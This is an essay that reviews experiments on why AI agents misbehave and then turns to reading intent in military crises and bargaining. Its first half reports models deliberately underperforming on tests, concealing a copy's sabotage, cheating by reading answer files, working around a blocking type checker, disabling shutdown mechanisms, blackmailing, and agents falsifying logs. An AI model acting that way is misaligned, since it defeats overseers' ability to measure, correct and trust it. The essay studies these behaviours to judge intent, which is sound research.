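| Kimi K2 Thinking guesses a secret number | Reads the answer from a file | The feedback on its guesses is always right | 76.8% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 takes an arithmetic test | Gives wrong answers on purpose | The documents no longer seem to ask for a low score | 60.5% | 4.2% |

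### What the changes revealed

In the email task, Kimi K2.5 found a legal review showing that the company's main client was a government agency in Myanmar that monitored ethnic minorities. Concern about this surveillance was the largest cause of its disclosures, but the disclosure rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several other reasons too. Testing one factor at a time would have missed the effect of the company's location. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate only from 65% to 59%, which could be chance. Once most of the other reasons were gone, the same move lowered it from 19% to 3%.

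Kimi also disclosed far more often to people with money at stake, doing so in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 29% of those to a reporter and 11% to landlords. When it had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors every time and ethics in 84% of runs, although removing the ethical problem had the biggest effect. When the researchers made it rank its motives, it usually put human rights first, which fits the experimental result better.

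Researchers gave DeepSeek R1 a maths test with a note from an earlier copy of R1. The copy wrote that it had made the questions too easy, so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. The researchers then asked R1 whether it had noticed anything suspicious. When the note instead said that the copy had tampered for fun, R1 kept quiet in only 1 of 86 runs, so it understood that such a note counted as suspicious. Its "no" answers about the weapons note were therefore deliberate concealment.

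R1 often reasoned that it should act consistently with the earlier copy because they were the same model. When the tampering was blamed on a developer instead of the copy, R1's concealment fell by a factor of six, compared with at most two for the other models. R1 doubted the note about equally often in both versions, so greater trust in its own copy doesn't explain the difference. The effect also depended on the note's closing appeal, "I hope you understand why I did this", so it was hardly a fixed loyalty to itself.

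In the number game, Kimi K2 Thinking cheated less as the feedback became more reliable, which suggests that it cheated because the task was hard. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, cheated in 6 of 99 runs. But when the researchers restarted K2.5 from the opening paragraph of one run in which it had cheated, it cheated in 25 of 29. An observer who saw only the final choices might mistake this variation for a mixed strategy, even though chance differences in the opening reasoning had made one choice much more likely.

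When the researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking about reading the file straight after it had done so, it defended this as legitimate about 80% of the time. It never defended this when they presented the same run as someone else's. An agent's sincere-sounding account of its own intentions may therefore be unreliable, even when the only obvious change is whose behaviour it is judging.

In the type-checking task, Kimi K2 Thinking had to install a tool that looks for programming errors and save the change, but the tool blocked the save because the code was already full of errors. In 13% of runs, Kimi worked around the block instead of fixing all the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix. If it had believed that it shouldn't fix them, it should sometimes have advised against fixing them when the researchers described the situation in the third person, but it never did.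 The researchers concluded that Kimi was avoiding effort.

To test whether Kimi knew that the user would object to its workarounds, the next experiment let it choose how thoroughly someone would review its work. An agent with something to hide should prefer a narrow review, but Kimi chose one no more often after a workaround than after honest work. This is weak evidence that Kimi didn't know the user would object, because it may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to hide it.

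The later post also lists ten alarming behaviours for which researchers found innocent explanations. In one, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, but stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing their maths problems. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs, but in only 18% after researchers deleted an instruction to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The blackmail case is less reassuring, because the deleted instruction may have supplied a motive and the rate was still high without it. The team chose the ten cases to show that innocent explanations exist, so the list doesn't show how common they are.

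### Did R1 and o3 fail on purpose?

In the arithmetic test, the models were given documentation saying that the developer would erase the arithmetic knowledge of any model that scored above 50% instead of deploying it. DeepSeek R1 deliberately scored low in 60.5% of runs and OpenAI's o3 in 31.6%. When the researchers reversed the rule so that low scores brought the penalty, the rate of low scores was about 1%, so lack of ability doesn't explain the failures.

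A model might fail a test because it wants to be deployed or keep its knowledge, or because it thinks the user wants a low score. R1's reasoning supported the second explanation. In one run, it included the question "We are to avoid being too good at arithmetic?"

Singh and Kroiz tried to remove that confusion without telling the models to do their best. In one version, they deleted the user's remark about wanting to see whether the model could be deployed, marked the passage about the penalty as a comment for developers and made the documentation longer. In another, they moved the passage into a log of past edits and explained there that the policy still applied but that the model wasn't supposed to see it. With the clarifications, R1's rate of deliberate failure fell to 4.2% and o3's to zero. Singh and Kroiz concluded that unclear instructions fully explained both models' behaviour.

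Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote a 2025 study of training against scheming, objected to the conclusion about o3. His team had found that o3 underperformed when a high score threatened its deployment or its capabilities, but not when it had other consequences. If o3 had only been unsure whether the user wanted a low score, it should have been just as unsure in both cases.

A co-author of the post replied that a threat to deployment confuses the model in a way that other penalties don't. The user's opening remark suggests that the model should try to be deployed, and this goal conflicts with scoring well only when the penalty blocks deployment. Schoen then produced results from prompts without the remark, with 200 samples per condition. In many of these results, o3 still underperformed significantly when its own deployment or knowledge was at stake, but it never did so significantly for the control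 consequences. The co-author accepted that this answered his objection.

He also withdrew the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour. He said the evidence from the team's own environment was consistent with confusion but far from conclusive, and that the o3 result could mislead readers who didn't know the earlier study. The team had no access to o3's full reasoning. He remained confident about R1, but agreed it would be good to vary the consequences for R1 too.

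Schoen agreed that confusion could explain o3's results in the team's environment if those results were considered alone, and said he didn't know R1 well enough to judge it. His study claimed only that some of o3's underperformance, not necessarily most of it, came from avoiding the consequences.

They still disagreed about how much it means when an edit makes misbehaviour disappear. Schoen argued that some combination of edits will almost always do that, and that developers could use this to explain away real misconduct. The post's author replied that the team had designed the edits for R1 and then tried them on o3 once, so they hadn't searched for a version that stopped o3 from misbehaving. That is a good answer to the charge of cherry-picking, but the edits could still have had side effects, such as when moving the penalty into a log may have made it less prominent as well as less confusing.

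An experiment that varied both the clarity of the request and the consequences, in a single environment, would separate the explanations.

| Request | Effect of a high score | If the model is only confused | If it only wants to avoid the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Threatens its deployment or knowledge | Often fails on purpose | Often fails on purpose |
| Unclear | Nothing the model cares about | Often fails on purpose | Does its best |
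| Clear | Threatens its deployment or knowledge | Does its best | Often fails on purpose |
| Clear | Nothing the model cares about | Does its best | Does its best |

Only the middle two rows distinguish the explanations, and each side can already cite a similar result for o3. Under Schoen's control consequences, which are close to the second row, o3 did its best, as it would if it cared about the consequences. With the clarified documents, which are close to the third row, it also did its best, as it would if it had been confused.

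Both results could be right if o3 fails on purpose only when it has something to lose and the request is vague enough to justify failing. Schoen similarly suspects that models often persuade themselves that the user wanted what they did. The full experiment would have to keep the penalty equally prominent and use the same prompts in every version, because the existing results come from different prompts.

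### An automated search for causes

Designing such experiments by hand takes a lot of work. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automates much of this work and was developed through Anthropic's fellowship programme. CHIVE collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. An investigating AI model picks out unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments on it. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in AI fees.

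In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function adds the two inputs in a way that lets its result exceed "max", but Gemma wrongly treated "max" as the upper limit in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the error in only one of 30. It had evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, so this was a repeated mistake with an identifiable cause.

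Thirty responses give only a rough estimate of a rate. If the true rate is 50% for both the original prompt and the edited one, the two measured rates will differ by more than about 25 percentage points one time in twenty. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as effective only if it changed the rate by at least 50 points and as ineffective only if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they left out edits that fell in between.

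The results were used to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. One answers questions about the activations, one describes them in ordinary language, and one breaks them down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour.

| What Claude could use | AUROC |
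|---|---|
| Transcript alone | 0.814 |
| Transcript and answers about activations | 0.810 |
| Transcript and descriptions of activations | 0.808 |
| Transcript and labelled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 as the predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 edits that worked. Claude could usually already see the feature and the behaviour in the transcript.

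Asking the model itself doesn't help much either. The team trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted its own behaviour about as well as the other model did, so there was no sign that a model has special knowledge of why it acts.

These results matter for claims about intent because Anthropic's safety reports use similar tools to support such claims, for example that a model knew it was concealing misbehaviour. In a summary for Anthropic's research blog, Karvonen and colleagues point out that these claims often imply a prediction. If a model bypassed a restriction because it thought this was legitimate, it wouldn't have done so had it known otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

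Most of the behaviours in the test were simple, such as coding errors and strange choices in stories. Deliberate misconduct might leave clearer traces in the activations. The test also excluded tools that alter activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment that Claude had to predict. Still, if a tool adds nothing in cases where researchers can check the answer, it is hard to rely on in other cases.

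### Incentives and instructions across 23 models

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) tested whether the same kinds of change have similar effects across many models. They built 11 environments in which an AI agent could do something its users hadn't approved, such as hiding a message that recommended shutting it down. They varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

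Six of the factors were strategic, meaning they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included a threat to replace the agent, human oversight, and a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. The other six included instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour, irrelevant text and the date. Each group accounted for about half of the explained variation, and for between 30% and 70% in most models. That split depends heavily on which factors the researchers chose, so the effects of individual factors are more informative.

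Giving the agent a goal, or a conflict with people's goals, multiplied the odds of unapproved behaviour by roughly 1.5. This would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, or 50% to 60%. When either factor had a large effect, that effect was an increase 92% of the time. Instructions not to do things people would disapprove of also had a large effect.

However, whether the unapproved action would work made little difference. An agent that hides a message to avoid being shut down has no reason to hide it if the shutdown will happen anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences. They caution that the prompts often mentioned whether the action would work less prominently than threats or goal conflicts, and that they don't know whether the models noticed it.

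An effect in the expected direction can also have an innocent cause. In one environment, a user asked the agent to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it unless the scenario contained a goal conflict. Their reasoning showed that they often stopped to ask the user for clarification, which may be a sensible response to a tense situation.

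UK AISI's summary of the study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, states that the results support claims of genuine misalignment in some earlier incidents. The paper itself says that it provides no direct evidence on such questions. This caution seems right, because the study shows much more clearly which changes matter than why they matter.

The researchers also took care to avoid a mistake that can make an incentive look important when it isn't. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs whatever its situation. A team writes 20 scenarios with a shutdown threat and runs each 30 times. There is about a 71% chance that at least one scenario will show misbehaviour in four or more runs, a rate of at least 13%. If the team picks that scenario and removes the threat, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, and the model will seem to have been protecting itself.

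Rerunning the original scenario would expose that mistake, but it would not show whether the model was reacting to a quirk of wording that happened to be removed along with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore developed their environments using random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, instead of perfecting a single scenario.

### When the test misleads

All of these experiments assume that an agent acting on purpose should change its behaviour when what it stands to gain or lose changes, while a confused agent should improve when someone explains more clearly what they want.

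Clearer instructions can also stop deliberate misbehaviour. They may take away an agent's excuse, or following them may matter more to the agent than what it would gain by misbehaving. In another case from the team's list of ten, Kimi K2 Thinking had to write instructions to improve an older model's maths, but it kept copying the answers to its practice problems into them. It stopped when it had to record after every turn whether it was at risk of doing this. The team took that as a sign of poor judgement, but an agent that was cheating deliberately might also stop if it had to keep such a record.

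A confused agent may also respond to consequences. R1 seems to have interpreted the penalty for high scores as a hint that the user wanted low ones, so changing the penalty would have changed its interpretation of the instructions. An agent that acts on purpose may not respond if it doesn't notice the new consequences, doesn't believe them or badly misjudges the risk.

The change may also have effects the experimenter didn't intend. Singh and Kroiz rarely got an edit right on the first try, and often learned from the models' reasoning that the models had interpreted it differently than intended. An investigator can reduce this problem by making the same point in several unrelated ways, as they did with the arithmetic test, and checking that the results agree.

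A harder problem is that the agent may realise it is in a test. The Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in one, and how often they did so depended on whether people would review their actions and whether those actions would work. Changing the consequences can therefore also change whether the agent believes they are real. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in the email task whether or not it mentioned a test, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

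Finally, the test only works if the behaviour recurs when the agent is rerun. CHIVE excludes any behaviour that occurs in less than 30% of responses. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, and far more to find out which changes make it rarer. Outside the laboratory, the agent may also have interacted with a live website or a person, which the investigator can't return to their starting point.

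## What a wrong reading costs in a military crisis

A government whose radar shows an intruding aircraft usually has to respond before anyone knows the cause, and it can't rerun the intrusion with one detail changed to find out. If it punishes an accident, the other side may see an unprovoked attack and hit back, possibly starting a war that neither chose. If it excuses a deliberate probe, the other side learns that probing is safe and will probably go further next time.

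### How sure a government needs to be

Let p be the probability that the act was deliberate. Let A be the cost of punishing an accident and B the cost of excusing an attack, each compared with the cost of the right response. Punishing is a mistake only if the act was an accident, so it costs (1 − p) × A on average. Excusing costs p × B. The government should therefore treat the act as deliberate when

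p × B > (1 − p) × A, or p > A / (A + B)

If A is 1 and B is 9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The government should then punish an act even if it thinks the act was probably an accident, as long as it puts the chance of an attack above 10%. If A is 9 and B is 1, it should hold back unless it is more than 90% sure of an attack.

More evidence helps only if it could move the probability of intent across the government's threshold for punishing. Evidence that favours intent three to one raises the probability from 20% to 43%. A government with a threshold of 10% would punish in either case, but one with a threshold of 30% would punish only after seeing the evidence.

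A limited response, such as a protest and extra patrols, is often better than either extreme. Suppose A and B are both 10, and the limited response leads to a loss of 1 after an accident and 4 after an attack. It is then the best of the three options whenever the probability of intent is between 14% and 69%.

In a military crisis, one wrong reading can do far more harm than the opposite one. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). Retaliating against the false alarm would have started a nuclear war. The harm from dismissing a real attack depended on whether the Soviet Union could still retaliate after absorbing it. A country whose missiles would survive can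 wait until it is nearly certain, while one that expects to lose them all is under pressure to fire early. Horowitz argues that countries confident of surviving a first strike are also less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation.

The estimate of p can be badly skewed. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) write in *Out of the Loop* that its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. In their account, this bias contributed to a scare later in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

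### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, while Russia was attacking Ukraine with more than 400 drones, some drones crossed into Poland. Prime Minister Donald Tusk told parliament that there had been 19 violations of Polish airspace over about seven hours, and officials later put the number at 21. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four of the drones.

Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, the drones had a range of no more than 700 km, and it was willing to hold consultations. Searchers found wreckage as far west as central Poland, which is hard to reconcile with that range if the drones came from the Russian mainland. Belarus, Russia's ally, said electronic jamming had sent the drones off course.

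The Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that one or two drones might stray because of a technical fault but that 19 could not. This is convincing only if the drones strayed independently. Suppose each of 400 drones had a 1% chance of straying into Poland. Four would do so on average, and the chance of 19 or more would be below one in ten million. But jamming or an error in a shared flight plan can divert a whole group at once, and the 19 violations would then be one accident. The number is strong evidence against separate faults but much weaker evidence against jamming.

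Sikorski also pointed out that the drones carried no explosives, which he took as a sign that Russia wanted to test Poland without starting a war. Unarmed drones do fit a deliberate probe, but many of these were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia sends to wear down Ukrainian air defences, and a decoy that strays by accident is often unarmed too. The lack of explosives would be stronger evidence of a probe if the drones that reached Poland were much less likely to carry them than those that flew into Ukraine that night.

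The most visible damage was in the village of Wyryki, where a house lost its roof. Many people assumed that a drone had hit it, but a week later the newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a stray missile from a Polish F-16 was responsible. The minister responsible for the security services said that everything pointed to a missile fired by a Polish aircraft. The damage was therefore no longer evidence against Russia, though it was still unclear why the drones had come.

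Poland's allies publicly disagreed about the cause. Donald Trump said it could have been a mistake, and Tusk replied that it wasn't. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's conduct reckless whether or not it was intentional.

Poland could shoot down the drones without knowing whether Russia had sent them deliberately. Suppose destroying a stray decoy does 1 unit of harm and letting an armed drone through does 50. Shooting is then justified if the chance that the drone is armed is above 1/51, or about 2%. Bombing a Russian launch site over an accident might do 1,000 units of harm, so the chance that the incursion was deliberate would have to be above 1,000/1,050, or about 95%. Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do when it feels threatened. On 12 September NATO announced an operation called Eastern Sentry, which sent more aircraft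 and air defences to its eastern members. These were sensible responses to a probe, and they would have done little harm if the drones had lost their way.

More incursions followed within days. On 13 September a drone spent about 50 minutes in Romanian airspace. Estonia said three Russian MiG-31 fighters flew in its airspace for 12 minutes on 19 September, which Russia denied. The Romanian case adds little evidence of intent, because Russian drones attacking Ukrainian ports on the Danube had strayed over that border before. The fighters are harder to explain by jamming, since they had pilots. If Russia was probing, Eastern Sentry hadn't yet deterred it.

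### Threats that a machine would carry out

Russia's drones were unmanned, but people had chosen to launch them. A government could go further and let a machine decide when to attack, as with Schelling's box that nobody can stop. The Soviet Union came close with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that, once switched on, it checked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and then for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it gave launch authority to an officer in a bunker, who made the final choice. Experts disagree about how the system worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

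Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing that human would make a threat more effective. They asked British respondents to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces there. Everyone read a vague warning first, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries. In one version of the explicit threat, Vladimir Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one of the two versions, while members of Parliament saw both in random order.

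The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the one under Putin's control.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO ignores the threat | Willingness to ignore it | Perceived chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
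| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

In the first study, 20% of people strongly opposed ignoring the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the other version. Respondents in that study read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later studies left this sentence out, which may explain why some of the differences shrank.

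The politicians' answers are harder to interpret. They put the chance of a nuclear launch at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the threat when it was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for giving in to one. Both explanations could hold even if the politicians found the automated threat no more believable.

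The first study's result is also puzzling, because a target should yield only if yielding makes it safer. Automation raised the perceived danger of defying Russia by 12.3 points, but it raised the perceived danger of an accident, which could happen even if NATO obeyed, by slightly more. On those averages, automation did not make giving in a better way to avoid nuclear war. People may have reacted to how frightening the threat was without comparing the two risks, or some may have seen a bigger gap between the risks than the averages show.

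The experiments also removed the difficulty of confirming that the automated system was switched on, which any real government would face. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that doubt about this could weaken the threat. A rival can't see a software setting as easily as a bomber taking off, and the threatener could change the setting back a minute after announcing it.

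### Why the intentions become harder to read

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which players signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their machines had. The speed of those machines then caused escalation the players hadn't intended. The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to de-escalate. They present the work as exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

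The players' tactic depends on a trade-off described in Lonergan's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025). Handing a decision to a machine can make a threat more credible, because the threatener has less opportunity to back down. But it makes any promise of restraint less credible, because the threatener may be unable to stop the machine once the target complies, and even doubt about whether it could weakens the promise.

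Delegation also separates the decision from the act. Suppose a navy programs its drones to fire on any vessel that comes within 2 km, and a month later one of them sinks a fishing boat. The drone followed its rule, but nobody in the navy wanted to sink that boat. A rival would need to know who wrote the rule, what they expected to happen and whether a commander could have overridden it. A modern AI system may have no written rule to find, and Lonergan notes that its own engineers may struggle to explain a particular decision.

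Observers tend to fill such gaps with intentions. The AI players in Payne's simulated crises took each other's accidents for aggression, and *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*, an article in Just Security, argues that humans are predisposed to see intention where there is none. It also warns that complicated AI systems blur the responsibility of designers, operators and regulators. After an accident, each may be able to say truthfully that it didn't choose the outcome.

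### "Malfunction" as an excuse

Machines give a government more ways to disguise an attack as an accident. A drone has no crew for the other side to capture and question, and drones do go off course. The government can blame jamming or a software fault and say that the records are secret.

The excuse that an incursion was accidental is more useful when real accidents are common. Suppose a rival's drones stray over the border eight times a year by accident, and the defender punishes an incursion only if it thinks the chance that it was deliberate is above 50%. The rival can add up to eight deliberate incursions a year without being punished, provided they look exactly like the accidents. If the threshold is 10%, even one deliberate incursion a year would exceed it, but the defender will then sometimes punish accidents. In choosing a threshold, the defender also has to consider that the rival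 will adapt to whatever it tolerates.

Poor maintenance can help a rival that wants to probe a defender, because each real accident makes the next excuse more believable. The defender can reduce this benefit by demanding the same remedy for every incursion, whatever its cause. If the owner of a stray drone always has to pay for the damage and ground that type of drone until the fault is found, the owner has a reason to prevent accidents and gains less from faking them. The defender can demand this without accusing the owner of aggression.

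*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments with American national security experts. When a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, the experts thought retaliation was more justified if the weapon used AI than if only humans had operated it. Just Security's article on research with the same finding says that the wish to retaliate may come mostly from a desire to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions.

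It can be reasonable to punish a rival for deploying a weapon it knew to be unreliable, even without believing that it intended the deaths. But if retaliation is likely even when the rival proves that its AI failed, the rival has less reason to report a malfunction honestly and may prefer to deny everything or blame a human operator.

In Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's other experiment, the experts were less likely to support military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when humans had. They may therefore give less weight to an AI system's conclusion that an attack was deliberate than to the same conclusion from a human analyst. Both experiments were surveys, and neither shows what the experts would advise a president to do in a real crisis in which American soldiers had died.

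### Making an accident easier to prove

A direct line between governments helps most when the owner of a stray machine reports the problem before the other side has to react. Suppose a rival sends such a warning in 60% of real accidents and before 10% of attacks disguised as accidents. A warning multiplies the odds of an accident over an attack by six, so it lowers a 30% probability of intent to about 7%, which changes the decision if the threshold for responding is 10%.

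A rival who knows this will start sending warnings before disguised attacks. If it does so as often as it does for accidents, a warning no longer helps to tell one from the other. Warnings can still save lives by giving people time to take cover or shoot the machine down. On the night of the Polish incursion, Belarus warned Poland that drones were coming, as Poland's chief of the general staff acknowledged. The warning was useful to the air defences, but it was weak evidence of Russia's intentions because it came from Russia's ally and not from the operator.

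Agreements on normal conduct can give an observer better evidence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their ships to keep clear of each other and banned mock attacks. Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, under which governments would share information about the military AI systems they deploy. He suggests the United States and China could build it on their existing talks about maritime incidents.

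Such rules work partly by making innocent behaviour more uniform. Suppose 30% of routine drone patrols and 60% of deliberate probes come within 10 km of a border. A probe is then twice as likely as a routine patrol to come this close, so an approach raises the probability of intent from 20% to 33%. If an agreement cuts the share of routine patrols that come this close to 3%, a probe is twenty times as likely to do so, and the same approach raises the probability from 20% to 83%. Cheating is still possible, but probes have fewer innocent flights to blend in with. The effect is weaker if jamming can still push many honest patrols within 10 km.

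The newest attempt at a channel covers AI in general. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also created a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and that the two leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

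On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, confirmed the plan for a direct line for the American and Chinese governments to warn each other. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected a meeting in Shenzhen later that month to take the dialogue further. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that on 17 November, the day before the regional summit in Shenzhen was due to open, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

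The experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, a distinction that the country receiving an alert would find hardest to check.

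Triolo pointed out that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise it might learn of a runaway agent from the country under attack. Even a company that reports honestly may have bad information. VOA recounts an incident in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that passed on such logs in good faith would give its rival false evidence. The channel would be more useful if the two sides agreed in advance which records to preserve and let technical staff compare copies that the agents couldn't alter.

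Secrecy and the speed of escalation will limit how much of this is possible. An air force that proves its drone malfunctioned may also reveal how to make the next one malfunction, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Officials also need at least minutes to verify an alert and contact each other, while the machines in RAND's wargame escalated faster than their players intended. A channel can prevent retaliation for an accident only if the weapons on both sides wait long enough for someone to use it.

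## What a wrong reading costs in bargaining and repeated dealings

A negotiator usually has more time than a government watching an intruder on radar, and can wait, ask questions or try out an offer. But delay costs money, and people who deal with each other repeatedly remember how the other side responded last time.

### Why the cause of erratic demands matters

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 120 for a small company whose owner could get 80 elsewhere. The owner asks for 150, then 95, then 200. He may be changing his demands on purpose, to wear the buyer down and hide how little he would accept. Or he may have misread his accounts and not know what the company is worth.

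Raising the offer for the company from 90 to 100 may fail in both cases. An owner who is using a tactic learns that it works and asks for more. A confused owner who thinks somebody else would pay 150 turns down 100 too. An independent valuation could change the confused owner's mind, but it wouldn't affect the owner using a tactic, who already knows what the company is worth.

Suppose the valuation costs the buyer 2 and would persuade a confused owner to sell at 100, a sale that gains the buyer 20. The buyer should then pay for the valuation if the chance that the owner is confused is above 2/20, or 10%. The same reasoning sets a government's threshold for punishing an incursion. A buyer who wrongly rules out confusion may walk away from a deal worth 40 to the two sides together, while a buyer who wrongly assumes the owner is confused loses 2 and some time. The owner's reaction to the valuation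 is also evidence of whether he is confused or holding out as a tactic, though a tactician might accept the valuation as a graceful way to settle.

### Obstinate bargainers and delay

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, modelled two people dividing a sum of money, either of whom may be obstinate. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share and rejects anything less, and a calculating one can imitate him. If both can make offers frequently, a calculating bargainer who reveals that he is not obstinate accepts the other's terms almost at once, so the dispute becomes a contest over who gives in first.

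Say two sides are dividing a sum of money. Each demands 60% and has a 5% chance of being obstinate, meaning it will never give in. Giving in yields 40%, and outlasting the other side yields 60%. If a week's delay costs 1% of whatever a bargainer eventually gets, waiting another week costs 0.4 percentage points. Waiting makes up for that loss if the other side has a 2% chance of giving in that week, because 2% of the 20-point gain is 0.4 points. In equilibrium each side gives in at about this rate, at a moment the other can't predict. Half of these disputes last more than 17 weeks, and after about 150 weeks only obstinate bargainers are still holding out.

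A calculating bargainer expects no more from drawn-out bargaining than the 40% he could have had on the first day, so delay destroys at least a fifth of the money's value. Holding out is also weak evidence of obstinacy, since a year of refusals raises the probability that the other side is obstinate only from 5% to 14%.

A slightly stronger reputation for obstinacy gets a bargainer a considerably larger share. If one side's initial chance of being obstinate is 10% instead of 5%, the other side gives in immediately half the time, and the first side's expected share rises from 40% to 50%.

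Abreu and Gul also prove that delay disappears as obstinate people become extremely rare, but only if the bargainers have enough different demands to choose from. If 60% were the only demand they could imitate, each would still have a 2% chance of giving in each week, however rare obstinate people were. With more choice, two equally patient bargainers would each ask for close to half.

The model gives little support to erratic demands as a tactic. Its obstinate bargainers are completely predictable, and imitating one means repeating the same number. An owner who asks for 150, then 95, then 200 has shown that he isn't committed to any of those prices. But nobody in the model misjudges what the money is worth, so it doesn't help a buyer recognise a confused owner.

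### One mistake between two retaliators

In repeated dealings, a partner's mistake can look like a betrayal. Game theorists study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one player's payoff.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Two such players, Ann and Bob, each earn 3 per round until Ann defects by mistake. In the next round, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 per round.

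Only another mistake can end this. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates by mistake, both are cooperating again. If the other player defects by mistake, both are defecting, and they stay there until a further mistake starts the turn-taking again. Let e be the small chance that a given player slips in a given round. A slip by either player ends mutual cooperation, but only a slip by one particular player restores it from turn-taking. In the long run, departures and returns must balance:

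2e × share of time cooperating = e × share of time taking turns

The same equation holds for mutual defection. The players therefore spend half their time taking turns and a quarter in each of the other two states, and average

¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, Mahadew and Shock (2026) credit Molander with showing in 1985 that tit-for-tat collapses under arbitrarily small error rates. In the long run, two players using it would do as well by choosing each move by coin toss. Rarer mistakes postpone the first breakdown, but they don't raise the long-run average payoff, because they also make recovery slower.

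### How much to forgive

A generous version of tit-for-tat cooperates with probability g after a partner defects. A higher g restores cooperation sooner after a mistake, but it also lets a partner gain more by defecting on purpose.

A partner who defects once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If he then goes back to cooperating, he faces retaliation with probability 1 − g and gets 0 instead of 3 when it comes. Defecting doesn't pay if

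3 × (1 − g) ≥ 2, or g ≤ 1/3
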